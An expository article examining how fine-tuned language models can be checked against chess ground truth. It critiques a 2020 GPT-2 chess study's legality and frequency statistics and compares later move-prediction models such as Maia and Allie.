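# Checking a fine-tuned language model against known ground truth: the case of chess

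## The claim, and the chess experiment behind it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers adjust millions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the program predicts a large body of existing writing well. It can then produce new writing of the same kind. It is generally hard to establish how far to trust this writing, but chess is an easier case because the rules are exact, a list of moves determines the position on the board, and databases hold millions of games that people have played. Such facts are true independently of the model, so researchers can use them as ground truth to check its output.

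In *Navigating Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, Philip Feldman and Antonio Bucchiarone (2020) took GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, and trained it further on descriptions of chess games. They then compared the text it produced with the known facts of chess. They argued that researchers can validate a model against known facts if it has been further trained on a chosen body of text, but can't do this for a general web-trained model. The experiment is early work on a model that was surpassed long ago. The argument is less dated, because anyone who wants to infer people's opinions from a language model still needs a reason to trust the results.

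### Predicting the next token

OpenAI described GPT-2's training objective as to "predict the next word, given all of the previous words" in a text. Strictly speaking the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens; a common word usually has a token to itself, while a rare word takes several. For every token in the vocabulary, the model calculates the probability that it comes next. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

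p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text, s₁ to sₙ are its tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given". To write something new, a program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is the opening text that a user supplies. Because the draws are random, one prompt leads to many different continuations, and a few thousand runs give a fair sample of what the model makes likely.

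Training usually comes in two rounds, and the first, pretraining, is much larger. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that other users had found the page worth reading. They removed duplicates and everything from Wikipedia, which left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. (Feldman and Bucchiarone put the figure at over 10 million pages.) Pretraining produces the base model. In the second round, fine-tuning, a developer continues the same next-token training on a smaller set of texts chosen for some purpose. This adjusts the base model's parameters to make the new texts more predictable, without distinguishing true sentences from false ones.

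In both rounds the model picks up learned associations, which are statistical links that make some words more probable after others. Feldman and Bucchiarone give a non-chess example from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. When they prompted it with "The prisoner was", around 40 to 50 per cent of the responses involved torture. They infer that a thorough search of online writing about prisoners would find a substantial link between prison and torture. That may well be right, but they measured the association only in the model and did not search the web to check.

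### Why a game came first

The gap between model and web mattered to them because they wanted to study people. They came to language models from agent-based simulation, in which simple software agents follow rules and researchers watch how the crowd behaves. A persistent problem with this method is connecting the simulated crowd to a real population. A model trained on what people had written seemed to offer that connection. Each run of a prompt could serve as a "synthetic agent" travelling through the beliefs in the text, and thousands of runs would sample a population in ways that surveys can't.

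To illustrate, Feldman and Bucchiarone ran GPT-2 on "The woman walked into the room" and "The man walked into the room" with the same random seed. Both continuations began with the same question, but the woman's then turned into a quarrel about who disliked whom, and the man's into a list of assault charges. They took this pair of samples and a second pair as a sign that the model contains gender-specific regions that prompts can explore. Four samples can only illustrate the claim, and even thousands would not show whether the regions match anything in the training text.

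So they first needed to find out "how accurately these models reflect the biases and beliefs" in the texts behind them. They called this impractical for some 10 million web documents, so they turned to a smaller collection where the answers were already available. There was a precedent in biology. Jesse Vig and colleagues had trained a model on proteins written as one-dimensional strings of amino acids, and had found the three-dimensional structure of the folded protein reflected inside the model. But folded proteins are far removed from human opinion, and most online text about human activity has no well-defined facts behind it. Games fall somewhere between the two, because people play them with their own habits and preferences, and anyone can look up the rules and results.

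Feldman and Bucchiarone give a further, slightly odd reason. They hold that the rules of a game are not facts but "agreed-upon beliefs", so a model that reproduces the rules of chess has reproduced something humans believe. A knight does move as it does only because players agree that it should. But that agreement is written down and is the same for both players and for every game in the collection, which is true of few beliefs about prisoners.

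### Squares, moves and ratings

Readers need to know only a little chess to follow the experiment. Each of the board's 64 squares has a two-character name. The letter, from a to h, gives the column, counted from White's left, and the digit, from 1 to 8, gives the row, counted from White's side. White's king starts on e1.

Most game collections use Portable Game Notation, or PGN, which readers of an internet newsgroup set out in the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994). A PGN file opens with labelled details such as the players' names, the date and the result, and then lists the moves. The start of a game might read:

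1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6 4. Bb5

White's and Black's moves alternate. N stands for a knight and B for a bishop, while a pawn has no letter. The square shown is where the piece lands. PGN normally leaves out the square the piece came from, since a reader who has followed the game can work it out. The standard also bars illegal moves from the move list.

Chess programs often exchange moves in a different form, which belongs to the Universal Chess Interface, or UCI. The protocol's own description, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, gives examples such as e2e4: the starting square followed by the square of arrival. The same seven moves become:

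e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5

This notation gives the starting square of each move but not the piece. You can tell that f1b5 is a bishop move only if you know that a bishop stands on f1. In either notation, the moves up to a given point, called the game prefix, determine the position exactly.

An Elo rating measures a chess player's strength, but only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. In the international chess federation's conversion table (FIDE, 2023), a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

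### The experiment

Others had trained GPT-2 on chess before Feldman and Bucchiarone. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, a January 2020 blog post, describes a version that the programmer Shawn Presser had trained on games in ordinary notation. It could play competitively for a while against a weak human player. Noever, Ciolino and Kalin, in *The Chess Transformer* (2020), fine-tuned GPT-2 on PGN files to play chess. Feldman and Bucchiarone insist that playing was not their goal. They also suspected that training on raw notation was partly why the hobbyists' models made so many errors, since PGN is a bare list of moves and hardly a language.

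They therefore turned the games into English. They downloaded about 23,000 games from the website The Week in Chess and ran them through a program that replaced the notation with sentences, varying the wording at random. The text for one game between the grandmasters Ian Nepomniachtchi and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave introduces the players and the opening, then gives White's first move as a "pawn from c2 to c4", where the PGN file has only "c4". Each sentence names the piece and both squares, which neither PGN nor UCI does, so the model has less to work out from the earlier moves.

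The conversion also added things that were never in the games. The English text calls Vachier-Lagrave's win in that game a "surprise victory", apparently because he had the lower rating, 2778 to his opponent's 2784. By FIDE's table, a six-point gap gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.51, so the result was not surprising. A model fine-tuned on this text learns from the person who wrote the templates as well as from the players.

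The result was 820,208 lines of text. The researchers used 700,013 of them for fine-tuning and held back 120,195 for evaluation. Their base model was the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, which OpenAI first reported as having 117 million parameters and later corrected to 124 million. GPT-3, which was already available when the study appeared, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many.

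Feldman and Bucchiarone queried the fine-tuned model with eight prompts that cover common events in the descriptions, among them "The game begins as", "In move 20", "Black takes white" and "Check." For each prompt they generated 100 batches of 100 lines, or 80,000 lines in all. A second program extracted the move number, colour, piece, starting square and destination square from every line, and the researchers stored these in a database with the prompt and the text. They parsed the human games into a similar table, then used the two tables to count illegal moves, compare how often each piece moved, and draw a map of the board.

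This design limits what the comparison can establish. Each generated line was 100 characters long, enough for about two moves in the English format. A prompt such as "In move 20" came with no earlier moves, so there was no definite position in which the next move would be allowed or forbidden. The model was completing typical sentences about chess rather than continuing a particular game.

### What the claim says

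Feldman and Bucchiarone's central claim, made in the paper's discussion, is that a general model trained on the web at large is "impossible to validate with respect to known ground truth", whereas "models adapted through finetuning can be" validated. They used chess for the validation but add that the results "should be more broadly applicable".

If "can be" means that at least one fine-tuned model can be checked this way, a single successful experiment is enough. But the contrast with general models suggests a stronger claim, that fine-tuning makes the check possible. To support that, one would want evidence that the base model can't be checked in the same way, and the paper reports no chess test of the base model. The paper also strengthens its negative claim about general models, describing the examination of a web-trained model at full scale as impractical in the introduction but impossible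 in the discussion.

"Validate" is ambiguous too. It can mean checking that a model is faithful to its training text or checking that it is right about the world, and a model can pass one check while failing the other. The template for the chess descriptions misspelled "higher-ranked" as "higer-ranked", and a sample from the fine-tuned model repeats the error, which is faithful to the training text but wrong as English. A sociologist who wants to know what people believe should test for faithfulness to the text, including its false beliefs. In chess the distinction rarely shows, because the recorded games obey the rules and a model faithful to them would mostly do so as well.

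Feldman and Bucchiarone say their method is meant for data such as social media, which they describe as not testable against a known ground truth. They were already looking at two collections of Twitter posts, one about COVID-19 and one about racism, and hoped to trace how mask-wearing in the United States went from a fringe habit to an accepted one and then to a polarizing one. Chess was meant to serve as a calibration, so that researchers could learn to trust the method where the answers are known before using it where they are not. The chess experiment therefore has to show more than that one model has learned some chess.

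### What there is to check against

Chess offers several kinds of ground truth. The rules determine whether a move is legal. The record of human play shows which moves people have made, and how often. The game prefix determines what stands on each square, and researchers can look for that information in the model's output or in its internal workings. The 2020 study had no game prefixes, so it looked only for the layout of the squares.

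A model can pass one of these checks and fail another on the same move. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, use the game whose opening moves appear above. After Black's third move, White's bishop on f1 can legally go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6, and the player chose b5. A model that predicts c4 has therefore found a legal move but not the one played. They score legality and matching the actual move separately, because predicting the actual move also takes some grasp of strategy.

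Whether a move is good is a separate question, and people use chess engines to judge that. These programs calculate ahead and evaluate the resulting positions. In the game that Slate Star Codex published, Presser's GPT-2 moved its queen to a5. The move was legal and familiar, because a queen on a5 often gives check to a white king on e1. This time White's queen was on e1, and it took the black queen. A reader who ran the game through an engine found that it had been close until then.

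## Checking moves against the rules

If a model writes that a bishop moved straight up a column, the piece and the two squares are enough to show that the move is illegal. Checking other moves, such as a bishop's move along a diagonal, requires knowing what else stood on the board, and sometimes what happened earlier in the game. A low rate of illegal moves is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules the researchers checked.

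### Two meanings of "legal"

A move satisfies movement legality if a piece of that type could ever travel between the two squares, whatever else is on the board. It satisfies position legality if all the rules allow it in the position that the game prefix produces. Chess players mean position legality when they call a move legal. The Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) requires a legal move to meet every relevant article on how the pieces move, castling and check.

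In the earlier game that begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White has a bishop on f1, two squares diagonally from h3. The move f1h3 satisfies movement legality because bishops move diagonally. But it is illegal because White's own pawn on g2 is in the way, and bishops can't jump over other pieces.

A move can also be illegal even when its path is clear. Suppose White plays f1b5 and Black replies d7d6. Only the black knight on c6 now stands between White's bishop and Black's king on e8. The knight could normally jump to b4, but this would expose the king to the bishop, and players may not leave their own king in check.

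The positions of the pieces may not show whether castling is legal. In this move, the king goes two squares towards one of its rooks, and the rook moves to the king's other side. A player whose king has already moved may not castle, even if the king has returned to its original square. The *en passant* capture of a pawn also depends on earlier moves, because it is allowed only on the move immediately after the enemy pawn advances two squares. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a test of how well models keep track of chess positions, therefore describes each position with 75 labels. Sixty-four give the contents of the squares, and the other 11 cover whose turn it is, the castling rights, any *en passant* capture and the move counters. A program can work out all 75 from the game prefix.

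Chess programmers call a move pseudo-legal if the piece can move that way and the occupied squares allow it, even if the move leaves the player's own king in check (Chessprogramming wiki, *Pseudo-Legal Move*).

### What the 2020 study counted

Feldman and Bucchiarone checked each move their model generated against the rules for that piece. Of 156,316 moves, 503 were illegal, or 0.32 per cent. (The text of the paper gives the total as 155,394, which leaves the rounded rate unchanged.) Pawns had the lowest error rate, at 0.03 per cent, and queens the highest, at 2.04 per cent.

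This tested only whether each piece moved in a way its type allows. Without a game's earlier moves, a program can check that a knight moved as knights do, but not whether a knight was on the starting square, a bishop's path was clear or the king was safe. Hugging Face's *GPT2 chess*, the released model's web page, recommends prompts of the same kind, including "White moves X from", where X is the name of a piece.

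One of the study's eight prompts, "The game begins as", comes close to supplying a position, since every game begins from the same one, in which White has exactly 20 legal moves. The first move after this prompt could have been checked for legality in that position, but the 0.32 per cent figure pools the results from all eight prompts.

The figure is also hard to compare with error rates for complete games. *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess* (Stöckl, 2021) reports that about 10 per cent of the moves were illegal in games from *The Chess Transformer*, the earlier attempt to fine-tune GPT-2 on raw notation, with fewer errors early in a game. The notation may be partly responsible, as Feldman and Bucchiarone suspected. But a model that writes whole games also has to keep track of the board, while theirs only had to name a piece and two squares it could move between. The easier test could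 account for much of the difference.

A model can still fail the easier test. Feldman and Bucchiarone also trained models on less text, and after 50,000 lines, 63.13 per cent of bishop moves and 38.13 per cent of queen moves were illegal. The average error rate across the six types of piece, weighted equally, was 22.00 per cent, compared with 0.47 per cent for the full model. The 0.47 per cent figure is higher than the pooled 0.32 per cent because the pieces with low error rates make more of the moves. The comparison shows that the model learned how the pieces move from the chess descriptions, and that it needed many of them.

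Feldman and Bucchiarone attribute the differences in error rate between pieces to freedom of movement. A pawn has few possible moves and a queen has many, so the model has more chances to go wrong with a queen. Comparing rooks with bishops would test this explanation. On an empty board, a rook can always reach 14 squares and a bishop can reach 7 to 13, so if the explanation is right, the model should have a higher error rate with rooks.

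In the 50,000-line model, the rook had a much lower error rate than the bishop. The rates for the six types of piece average 22.00 per cent, so they add up to 132 percentage points. Bishops and queens account for about 101 of these, leaving 31 for pawns, knights, rooks and kings together. The rook's error rate was therefore at most 31 per cent, less than half the bishop's. The queen, which can move like a rook or a bishop, also had a lower error rate than the bishop.

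A more basic difficulty with the explanation is that a piece with more freedom also has more right answers, so a model that had learned nothing about movement would do best with queens. Two different squares picked at random make a possible move for a queen 36 per cent of the time, for a rook 22 per cent and for a bishop 14 per cent.

The names of the squares may matter more than a piece's freedom of movement. A rook's move keeps either the letter or the digit, as in a1 to a5, so the model can get it right by repeating one character. A bishop's move changes both by the same number of steps, as in f1 to b5, and that pattern is presumably harder to learn from a small amount of text. Neither explanation is complete, because neither predicts that the queen's error rate would overtake the bishop's as the training text grew. In the full model the queen's rate was 2.04 per cent, while the same arithmetic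 puts the bishop's at no more than about 0.8 per cent.

### Testing a move in its position

Toshniwal and colleagues trained their model on games in UCI notation with one token for each square, so the move f1b5 consists of the tokens f1 and b5. To test the model, they entered the first moves of a game and the starting square of the next move, then read the model's next token as its choice of destination.

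Given the prefix e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 and the starting square f1, the model has to predict a destination for White's bishop. A test of movement legality would accept any of the seven squares on the bishop's diagonals. A test of position legality would reject g2, where White has a pawn, and h3, which that pawn blocks, leaving e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6.

Suppose the model ranks c4 as the most probable destination, followed by b5, e2, g2 and d3. Toshniwal and colleagues would score this answer in three ways:

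- Exact-move accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model's first choice is the move that the player made. Here the first choice is c4 and the player chose b5, so the answer counts as wrong.
- Legal-move accuracy is the share for which the first choice is legal. The answer counts as right, because c4 is legal.
- R-precision looks further down the ranking. If a position has R legal destinations, it is the number of legal squares among the model's top R choices, divided by R. Four of the top five are legal here, which gives 4/5, or 80 per cent.

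The model had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, but the researchers trained it from scratch on chess games alone. They trained three versions, on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games, and tested them with 1,000 prompts from a separate set of games. Each prompt began with the first 51 to 100 moves of a game, a sequence that had never appeared in training. No prompt asked for a pawn move, because pawns have few options. Toshniwal's 2022 dissertation, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, has a chapter on these experiments. It gives the following results for prompts that name the starting square of the move actually played.

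| Training games | Exact-move accuracy | Legal-move accuracy | R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 26.7% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| 50,000 | 42.2% | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| 200,000 | 52.0% | 97.7% | 85.6% |

A legal-move accuracy of 97.7 per cent, dozens of moves into unfamiliar games, is much stronger evidence than a low rate of movement errors, because the model has to take account of the other pieces. The exact-move figures measure how often the model matches the player's move. A program that chose at random from the roughly five legal destinations would do so 19.6 per cent of the time. The model does much better, but a good player could also fail to match another player's move about half the time.

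R-precision is lower than legal-move accuracy at every size. Toshniwal attributes this to the training data, which consist of real games. People seldom play legal but pointless moves, so training does little to raise the probability the model gives them. For the same reason, the task is harder when the prompt names some other piece that could legally move. In that case, the model trained on 200,000 games predicts a legal destination 91.9 per cent of the time.

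All these prompts give the model a square from which a legal move exists, so the researchers devised a second task in which the model has to find the piece itself. Ordinary UCI notation never names pieces, so they trained further versions of the model on games in which a letter for the type of piece sometimes came before the move. For the largest training set, they added the letter to 15 per cent of moves. They could then end a prompt with B, for bishop, and read the next token as a starting square. In the example, White has bishops on c1 and f1, and both can move.

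These versions chose the square of a movable piece of the right type 91.3 per cent of the time after 15,000 games, 98.2 per cent after 50,000 and 100.0 per cent after 200,000. The game prefix in the prompts still contained no piece letters, so the model had to follow each piece from its starting square through the moves. The best of these versions chose the piece that the player actually moved 91.8 per cent of the time. However, there was often only one movable piece of the right type, so a random choice among such pieces would have been right 86.0 per cent of the time.

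If the model relies on the game prefix, removing part of it should reduce accuracy. Toshniwal and colleagues tested a version that could attend to only the 50 most recent tokens, or about 25 moves. With 50,000 training games, this limit lowered legal-move accuracy from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent. A piece may stay for a long time on the square where an early move put it, and a model that can't look back that far is less able to track it.

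### More games and larger models

Stöckl studied whether a model learns the rules better with more games or with more parameters. He fine-tuned the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 on 99,604, 577,202 and 2,163,417 games from the chess website Lichess. Training the large model on the largest set took too long to produce usable results. The games were in standard notation, without the starting squares. He then had each model continue a game, drawing moves at random among the likely ones, and counted the legal moves before the first illegal one.

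This measure is demanding because small error rates add up over a game. If each move had the same independent chance q of being legal, a model would make q/(1 − q) legal moves on average before its first illegal one. That is about 3 moves when q is 74.0 per cent and about 42 when q is 97.7 per cent.

Stöckl used three kinds of starting position. The easiest were five common openings, after one move by each side. These appear many times in a model's training data, so it can get some way by repeating memorized moves. The second kind were positions ten moves into real games that were not in the training data. The hardest were positions after ten random moves. These look unlike anything in human games, so memorized moves are of little use, although the rules are the same.

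Starting from the openings, models trained on the smallest set did clearly worse than the rest, and the medium model trained on the medium set did best. From real and random positions, every model did better with more training games, while parameter count made little or no difference. After random moves, the models managed only a few legal moves on average. The evidence on data is fairly consistent across the three tests, but the evidence on model size is weaker because the opening test used only 25 games per model, so small differences could easily have gone unnoticed. Schmid, Maag and colleagues also found, in *Language Models Explore the Linguistics of Chess*, that GPT-2 improved with more games. They trained on up to a million games, and their best model averaged up to 50 correct moves per game.

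Developers usually judge a language model by how often it predicts the next token correctly, or by its perplexity, which falls as the model gives the actual text a higher probability. Stöckl's models with the least training data improved fastest on both measures, but they also broke the rules of chess soonest. Anyone who looked only at the standard scores would have picked the wrong models, which is a good reason to check moves against the rules directly.

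He also shows that a plausible move can be illegal. In a complicated position from a famous game, the last move had captured a piece on the d column. The model favoured recapturing there with a rook or a queen, but neither move was possible. Captures often lead to recaptures in chess, so the model had learned a sound association but applied it where the rules did not allow a recapture.

### Why no one has to label the answers

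A program can calculate whether a chess move is legal, whereas checking what a model writes about history requires somebody to look up the answers or write them down in advance. The program sets up the starting position, plays through the game prefix, lists the legal moves and looks for the model's move in the list. Toshniwal and colleagues used python-chess, a free software library, for the data processing steps that required knowledge of chess. Any recorded game or series of random legal moves can supply new test positions, so the number of test questions is practically unlimited. Two researchers who run the same check will get the same result.

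When it reads a move, python-chess also reports separate errors for text that isn't a move, a move that is illegal in the position, and notation that could refer to more than one move. In *ChessArena* (2025), a test of language models as chess players, 7.44 per cent of the answers in positions with many pieces were unreadable and 5.48 per cent were illegal moves. Counting both as illegal would more than double the apparent rate of illegal moves. The 2020 study has the opposite problem, because its error rate leaves out sentences too garbled for the program to extract a move from.

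Checking requires some judgement when the model writes freely about chess instead of giving a move. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of errors in chess commentary, has a second language model check the claims with tools that list the legal moves or look up the piece on a square. The tools' answers are exact, but the second model still has to decide what the commentary claims. All these methods also need rules that a computer can execute. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025), which scores a model's description of a position by the moves that the described position would allow, lists this requirement as a limitation because less formal subjects may have no such rules.

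When a model makes an illegal move in a known position, the program can identify which rule the model broke. Toshniwal sorts the wrong destinations into four groups. In the first, no type of piece could move between the two squares. Every model made this error fewer than five times in 1,000 prompts. The table shows the other three groups for the same models and prompts as before.

| Training games | Wrong movement for the piece | Path blocked | King left in check |
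|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

Moves that don't suit the piece almost disappear with more training. Moves through blocked paths and moves that leave the king in check also become less common, but much more slowly. To avoid these errors, the model has to combine the locations of several pieces, each of which it must work out from the earlier moves. Toshniwal suggests that models may do this partly by imitating the training games instead of learning a general method. The results for pieces that the player did not move fit this suggestion. With 200,000 training games, 12 moves left the king in check when the prompt named the piece actually played, and 49 did when it named another piece. But part of the increase arises because king moves are especially prone to this error, and the king was the piece to move in about 33 per cent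 of the second set of prompts, compared with 13 per cent of the first.

The table also gives a rough idea of what the 2020 test could have missed. Of the 23 illegal moves by the model with the most training, 22 were consistent with how the piece moves, so a test of movement legality would have given an error rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 2.3 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the English sentences name the piece, whereas a model that reads UCI notation has to work out which piece is on the square.

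## Checking moves against the record of human play

In the game that begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White can move the bishop from f1 to a6, where a black pawn can take it for nothing. A legality check accepts this move and the bishop's other four, but few players would make it. A model that kept making it would follow the rules but be a bad guide to how people play. Anyone who wants to learn about people from a model, as Feldman and Bucchiarone did, also has to compare its moves with recorded games.

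Here the ground truth is how often people play a move, instead of a yes or no, and it depends on whose games the researchers count. The grandmasters in Feldman and Bucchiarone's example game were rated close to 2780. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that the average rating on Lichess, which supplied the games for most later studies, was 1525, and that only a tenth of players were above 2000. The two rating systems are not directly comparable, but these are clearly different populations. Ratings also vary in meaning within Lichess. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2* that a rating of 1800 indicates weaker play in "rapid" games than in the shorter "blitz" games.

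Researchers can compare a model with such a record in two ways. An aggregate statistic is a figure pooled over many games, such as the share of all moves made by knights. A conditional statistic describes a given situation, such as how often players rated 1500 choose each move in one position. The aggregate is a weighted average of the conditional figures:

share of knight moves = sum over all positions of (how often the position occurs × how often players move a knight in it)

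A model can match how often people move each type of piece overall while playing very differently from them. Suppose two positions are equally common, and people always move a knight in the first and a bishop in the second. A model that does the reverse will match the human shares of 50 per cent each, even though it never moves the piece that people move in that position.

### How often each piece moves

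In the 2020 study, Feldman and Bucchiarone used an aggregate statistic, the number of moves each type of piece made in the human games and in the model's text. The table gives their counts and the shares recalculated from them.

| Piece | Human moves | Model moves | Human share | Model share | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | 49,386 | 51,408 | 26.4% | 32.9% | +6.5 |
| Rooks | 31,507 | 25,997 | 16.8% | 16.6% | −0.2 |
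| Bishops | 28,263 | 19,310 | 15.1% | 12.4% | −2.8 |
| Knights | 31,493 | 23,369 | 16.8% | 14.9% | −1.9 |
| Queens | 22,818 | 16,260 | 12.2% | 10.4% | −1.8 |
| Kings | 23,608 | 19,972 | 12.6% | 12.8% | +0.2 |
| Total | 187,075 | 156,316 | 100% | 100% | |

The published table gives the human total as 188,324, which is 1,249 more than the sum of its rows. Feldman and Bucchiarone calculated the human percentages from the larger number, so they report 26.2 per cent for pawns, and their six human shares add up to 99.2 per cent. This error is too small to affect any conclusion.

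The size of the human sample is more puzzling. It has 188,324 moves, or about eight for each of the 23,000 games, while the example game in the paper has 116. The human column can therefore cover only a small part of the collection, and the paper doesn't explain how that part was chosen. The choice could matter because pawns make many of the moves in an opening and kings become more active towards the end of a game.

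Feldman and Bucchiarone call the two sets of shares "substantially similar", citing as their main evidence a correlation of 0.978. The recalculated shares give the same figure. But the correlation is based on only six points, and both people and the model move pawns much more often than any other piece, which is enough to produce a high correlation almost regardless of the other five points. Without pawns, the correlation falls to 0.864, which for five points just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

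Correlation is also the wrong measure because it shows how closely the points follow a straight line, not whether the model's shares equal the human ones. If a model doubled each human share's distance from the average of 16.7 per cent, pawns would make 36.1 per cent of its moves and queens 7.7 per cent, but its correlation with the human shares would still be 1.

Total variation distance measures the difference between the two distributions more directly. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, or the smallest share of the model's moves that would have to be reassigned to other pieces to make the distributions equal. For Feldman and Bucchiarone's model, it is about 6.6 percentage points. A model that used all six types of piece equally often would be 10.1 points from the human shares, as would the imaginary model with the perfect correlation, so Feldman and Bucchiarone's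 model was only about a third closer than either.

They also report a chi-square test. The standard version for a table like this starts from the hypothesis that human and model moves come from the same mix of pieces, and calculates how many moves of each kind to expect if that were true. Pawns made 29.4 per cent of all the moves in the two columns together, so one would expect 54,911 human pawn moves and 45,883 by the model. Each actual count is 5,525 away from its expected value. The test squares each such gap, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

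χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

For the whole table this comes to about 2,120, and pawns contribute more than half. With 5 degrees of freedom, two samples from the same mix would give about 5 on average and exceed 11.1 only one time in twenty. The result firmly rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

Feldman and Bucchiarone cite their chi-square result (p < 0.0001) as support for the similarity. They describe the rejected hypothesis as one on which the two populations "are random with respect to each other", so that rejecting it would support similarity. For this table, however, rejection is evidence that the populations differ. The test does exaggerate the difference. With more than 340,000 moves, even a trivial difference would be significant, and the test assumes that moves are independent, which moves from the same game are not. Cramér's V, which measures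 the strength of the difference from 0 to 1 and corrects for sample size, is only about 0.08. The mix of pieces is recognizably human, though with a clear excess of pawn moves.

The paper's conclusion goes further and calls the two populations "statistically similar with a > 97% probability". This figure appears to be the same correlation coefficient, 0.978, which is not a probability.

The prompts may explain part of the excess of pawn moves. One of the eight, "The game begins as", leads straight into an opening. The researchers' choice of prompts therefore set the mix of game stages in the model's moves, while the mix in the human moves depended on the sample of games. The researchers had stored the move numbers, so they could have made a simple and fairer comparison between moves with the same number, such as move 20 in the model's text and move 20 in the games.

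### Matching the shares while breaking the rules

Feldman and Bucchiarone also trained models on less text. Most of the bishop moves from the one trained on 50,000 lines were illegal. Yet the researchers report that, for all of these models, each piece's share of the moves still correlated strongly with its share in human play. They don't publish the shares, and a strong correlation is easy to get with six points, so the match may have been loose. Still, somebody who looked only at this correlation would have had little reason to prefer the full model to one that had barely learned how a bishop moves.

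This is not very surprising, because every sentence about a move in the training text names the piece, so a model can learn how often "pawn" follows "moves" without learning anything about how pawns move. A program with no language model could match the piece shares almost exactly by choosing pieces at the rates humans move them and then picking two squares at random, but most of its moves would be illegal.

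Feldman and Bucchiarone find the result encouraging. They infer that fairly small collections of text may be enough to answer broad questions about a population, while detailed questions need much more text. That may be true of questions about overall frequencies. But it also means that a correct overall frequency is weak evidence that the model has learned anything more detailed, including the rules.

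### Predicting the next move

McIlroy-Young and colleagues published their study in the same year and started from the same distinction. Chess websites offer weakened engines so that ordinary players have a chance of winning. Such an engine may win as often as a player rated 1500, an aggregate match, without making the moves that player would make.

They therefore gave each program positions from real games and measured its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which its first choice was the move that the player made. This resembles the exact-move accuracy that Toshniwal and colleagues used, but the task is harder because the program doesn't receive the starting square of the move. The test covered nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, with 10,000 games in each. The researchers left out each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than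 30 seconds left.

Stockfish, a leading chess engine, matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the human moves, depending on how far ahead it looked. Even the version with the shallowest search predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, so limiting the search made Stockfish weaker without making it play more like a weak human. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched 46 per cent at best, and each version matched about the same share of moves at every player rating.

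McIlroy-Young and colleagues then took the type of neural network that Leela uses and trained it on human games instead. The result, Maia, is a set of nine models, each trained on 12 million games from a single rating band. A Maia model looks at the position and the last six moves by each side, and names the most likely move without calculating ahead. (Letting it calculate ahead made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points.)

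The accuracy of each Maia model peaks close to the rating of the players it learned from. The 1100 model is most accurate on players in the 1200 band, at 50.8 per cent, and the 1900 model on players in the 1900 band, at 52.9 per cent. When the 1900 model predicts the moves of players rated 1100, its accuracy drops to 46 per cent. This is good evidence that the models have learned what distinguishes one level of play from another, which a pooled statistic could not have shown. The levels still have a lot in common, as the 1100 and 1900 models choose the same move in 65 per cent of positions.

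Maia-2 replaces the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Tang and colleagues trained it on 169 million rapid games and report an accuracy of 53.25 per cent, against 51.39 per cent for the best single Maia model. Maia-2 scored 51.72 per cent on players rated below 1600, 54.15 per cent on those from 1600 to 2000 and 53.87 per cent on those above 2000. The 53.25 per cent is the unweighted average of these three scores, although players above 2000 supplied less than 8 per cent of the test positions. Counting every position equally would give 52.8 per cent.

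A single model also gives a more believable picture of how people improve. The predicted probability of the best move should rise with a player's rating. It rose steadily across the full range of ratings in about 1 per cent of positions with the separate Maia models, and in 27 per cent with Maia-2. Tang and colleagues also varied the player's and opponent's ratings independently. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22 per cent of positions, and changing the opponent's did so in up to 6 per cent.

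*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, which is closer to the 2020 experiment because it is a language model. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues started from the parameters of a medium-sized GPT-2, gave it a new vocabulary in which each possible move is one token, and trained it on 91 million blitz games from Lichess. Each game begins with tokens for the two players' ratings. Allie matched 55.7 per cent of human moves. Its first choice was legal in almost every position from a human game, so nearly all its misses were legal moves that the player didn't choose.

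The most accurate Maia model so far is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*. It processes the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, together with the seven previous positions. Its developers tested it on the 884,049 positions from blitz games that Zhang and colleagues had assembled, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
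|---|---|---|
| Maia (model nearest to the player's rating) | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

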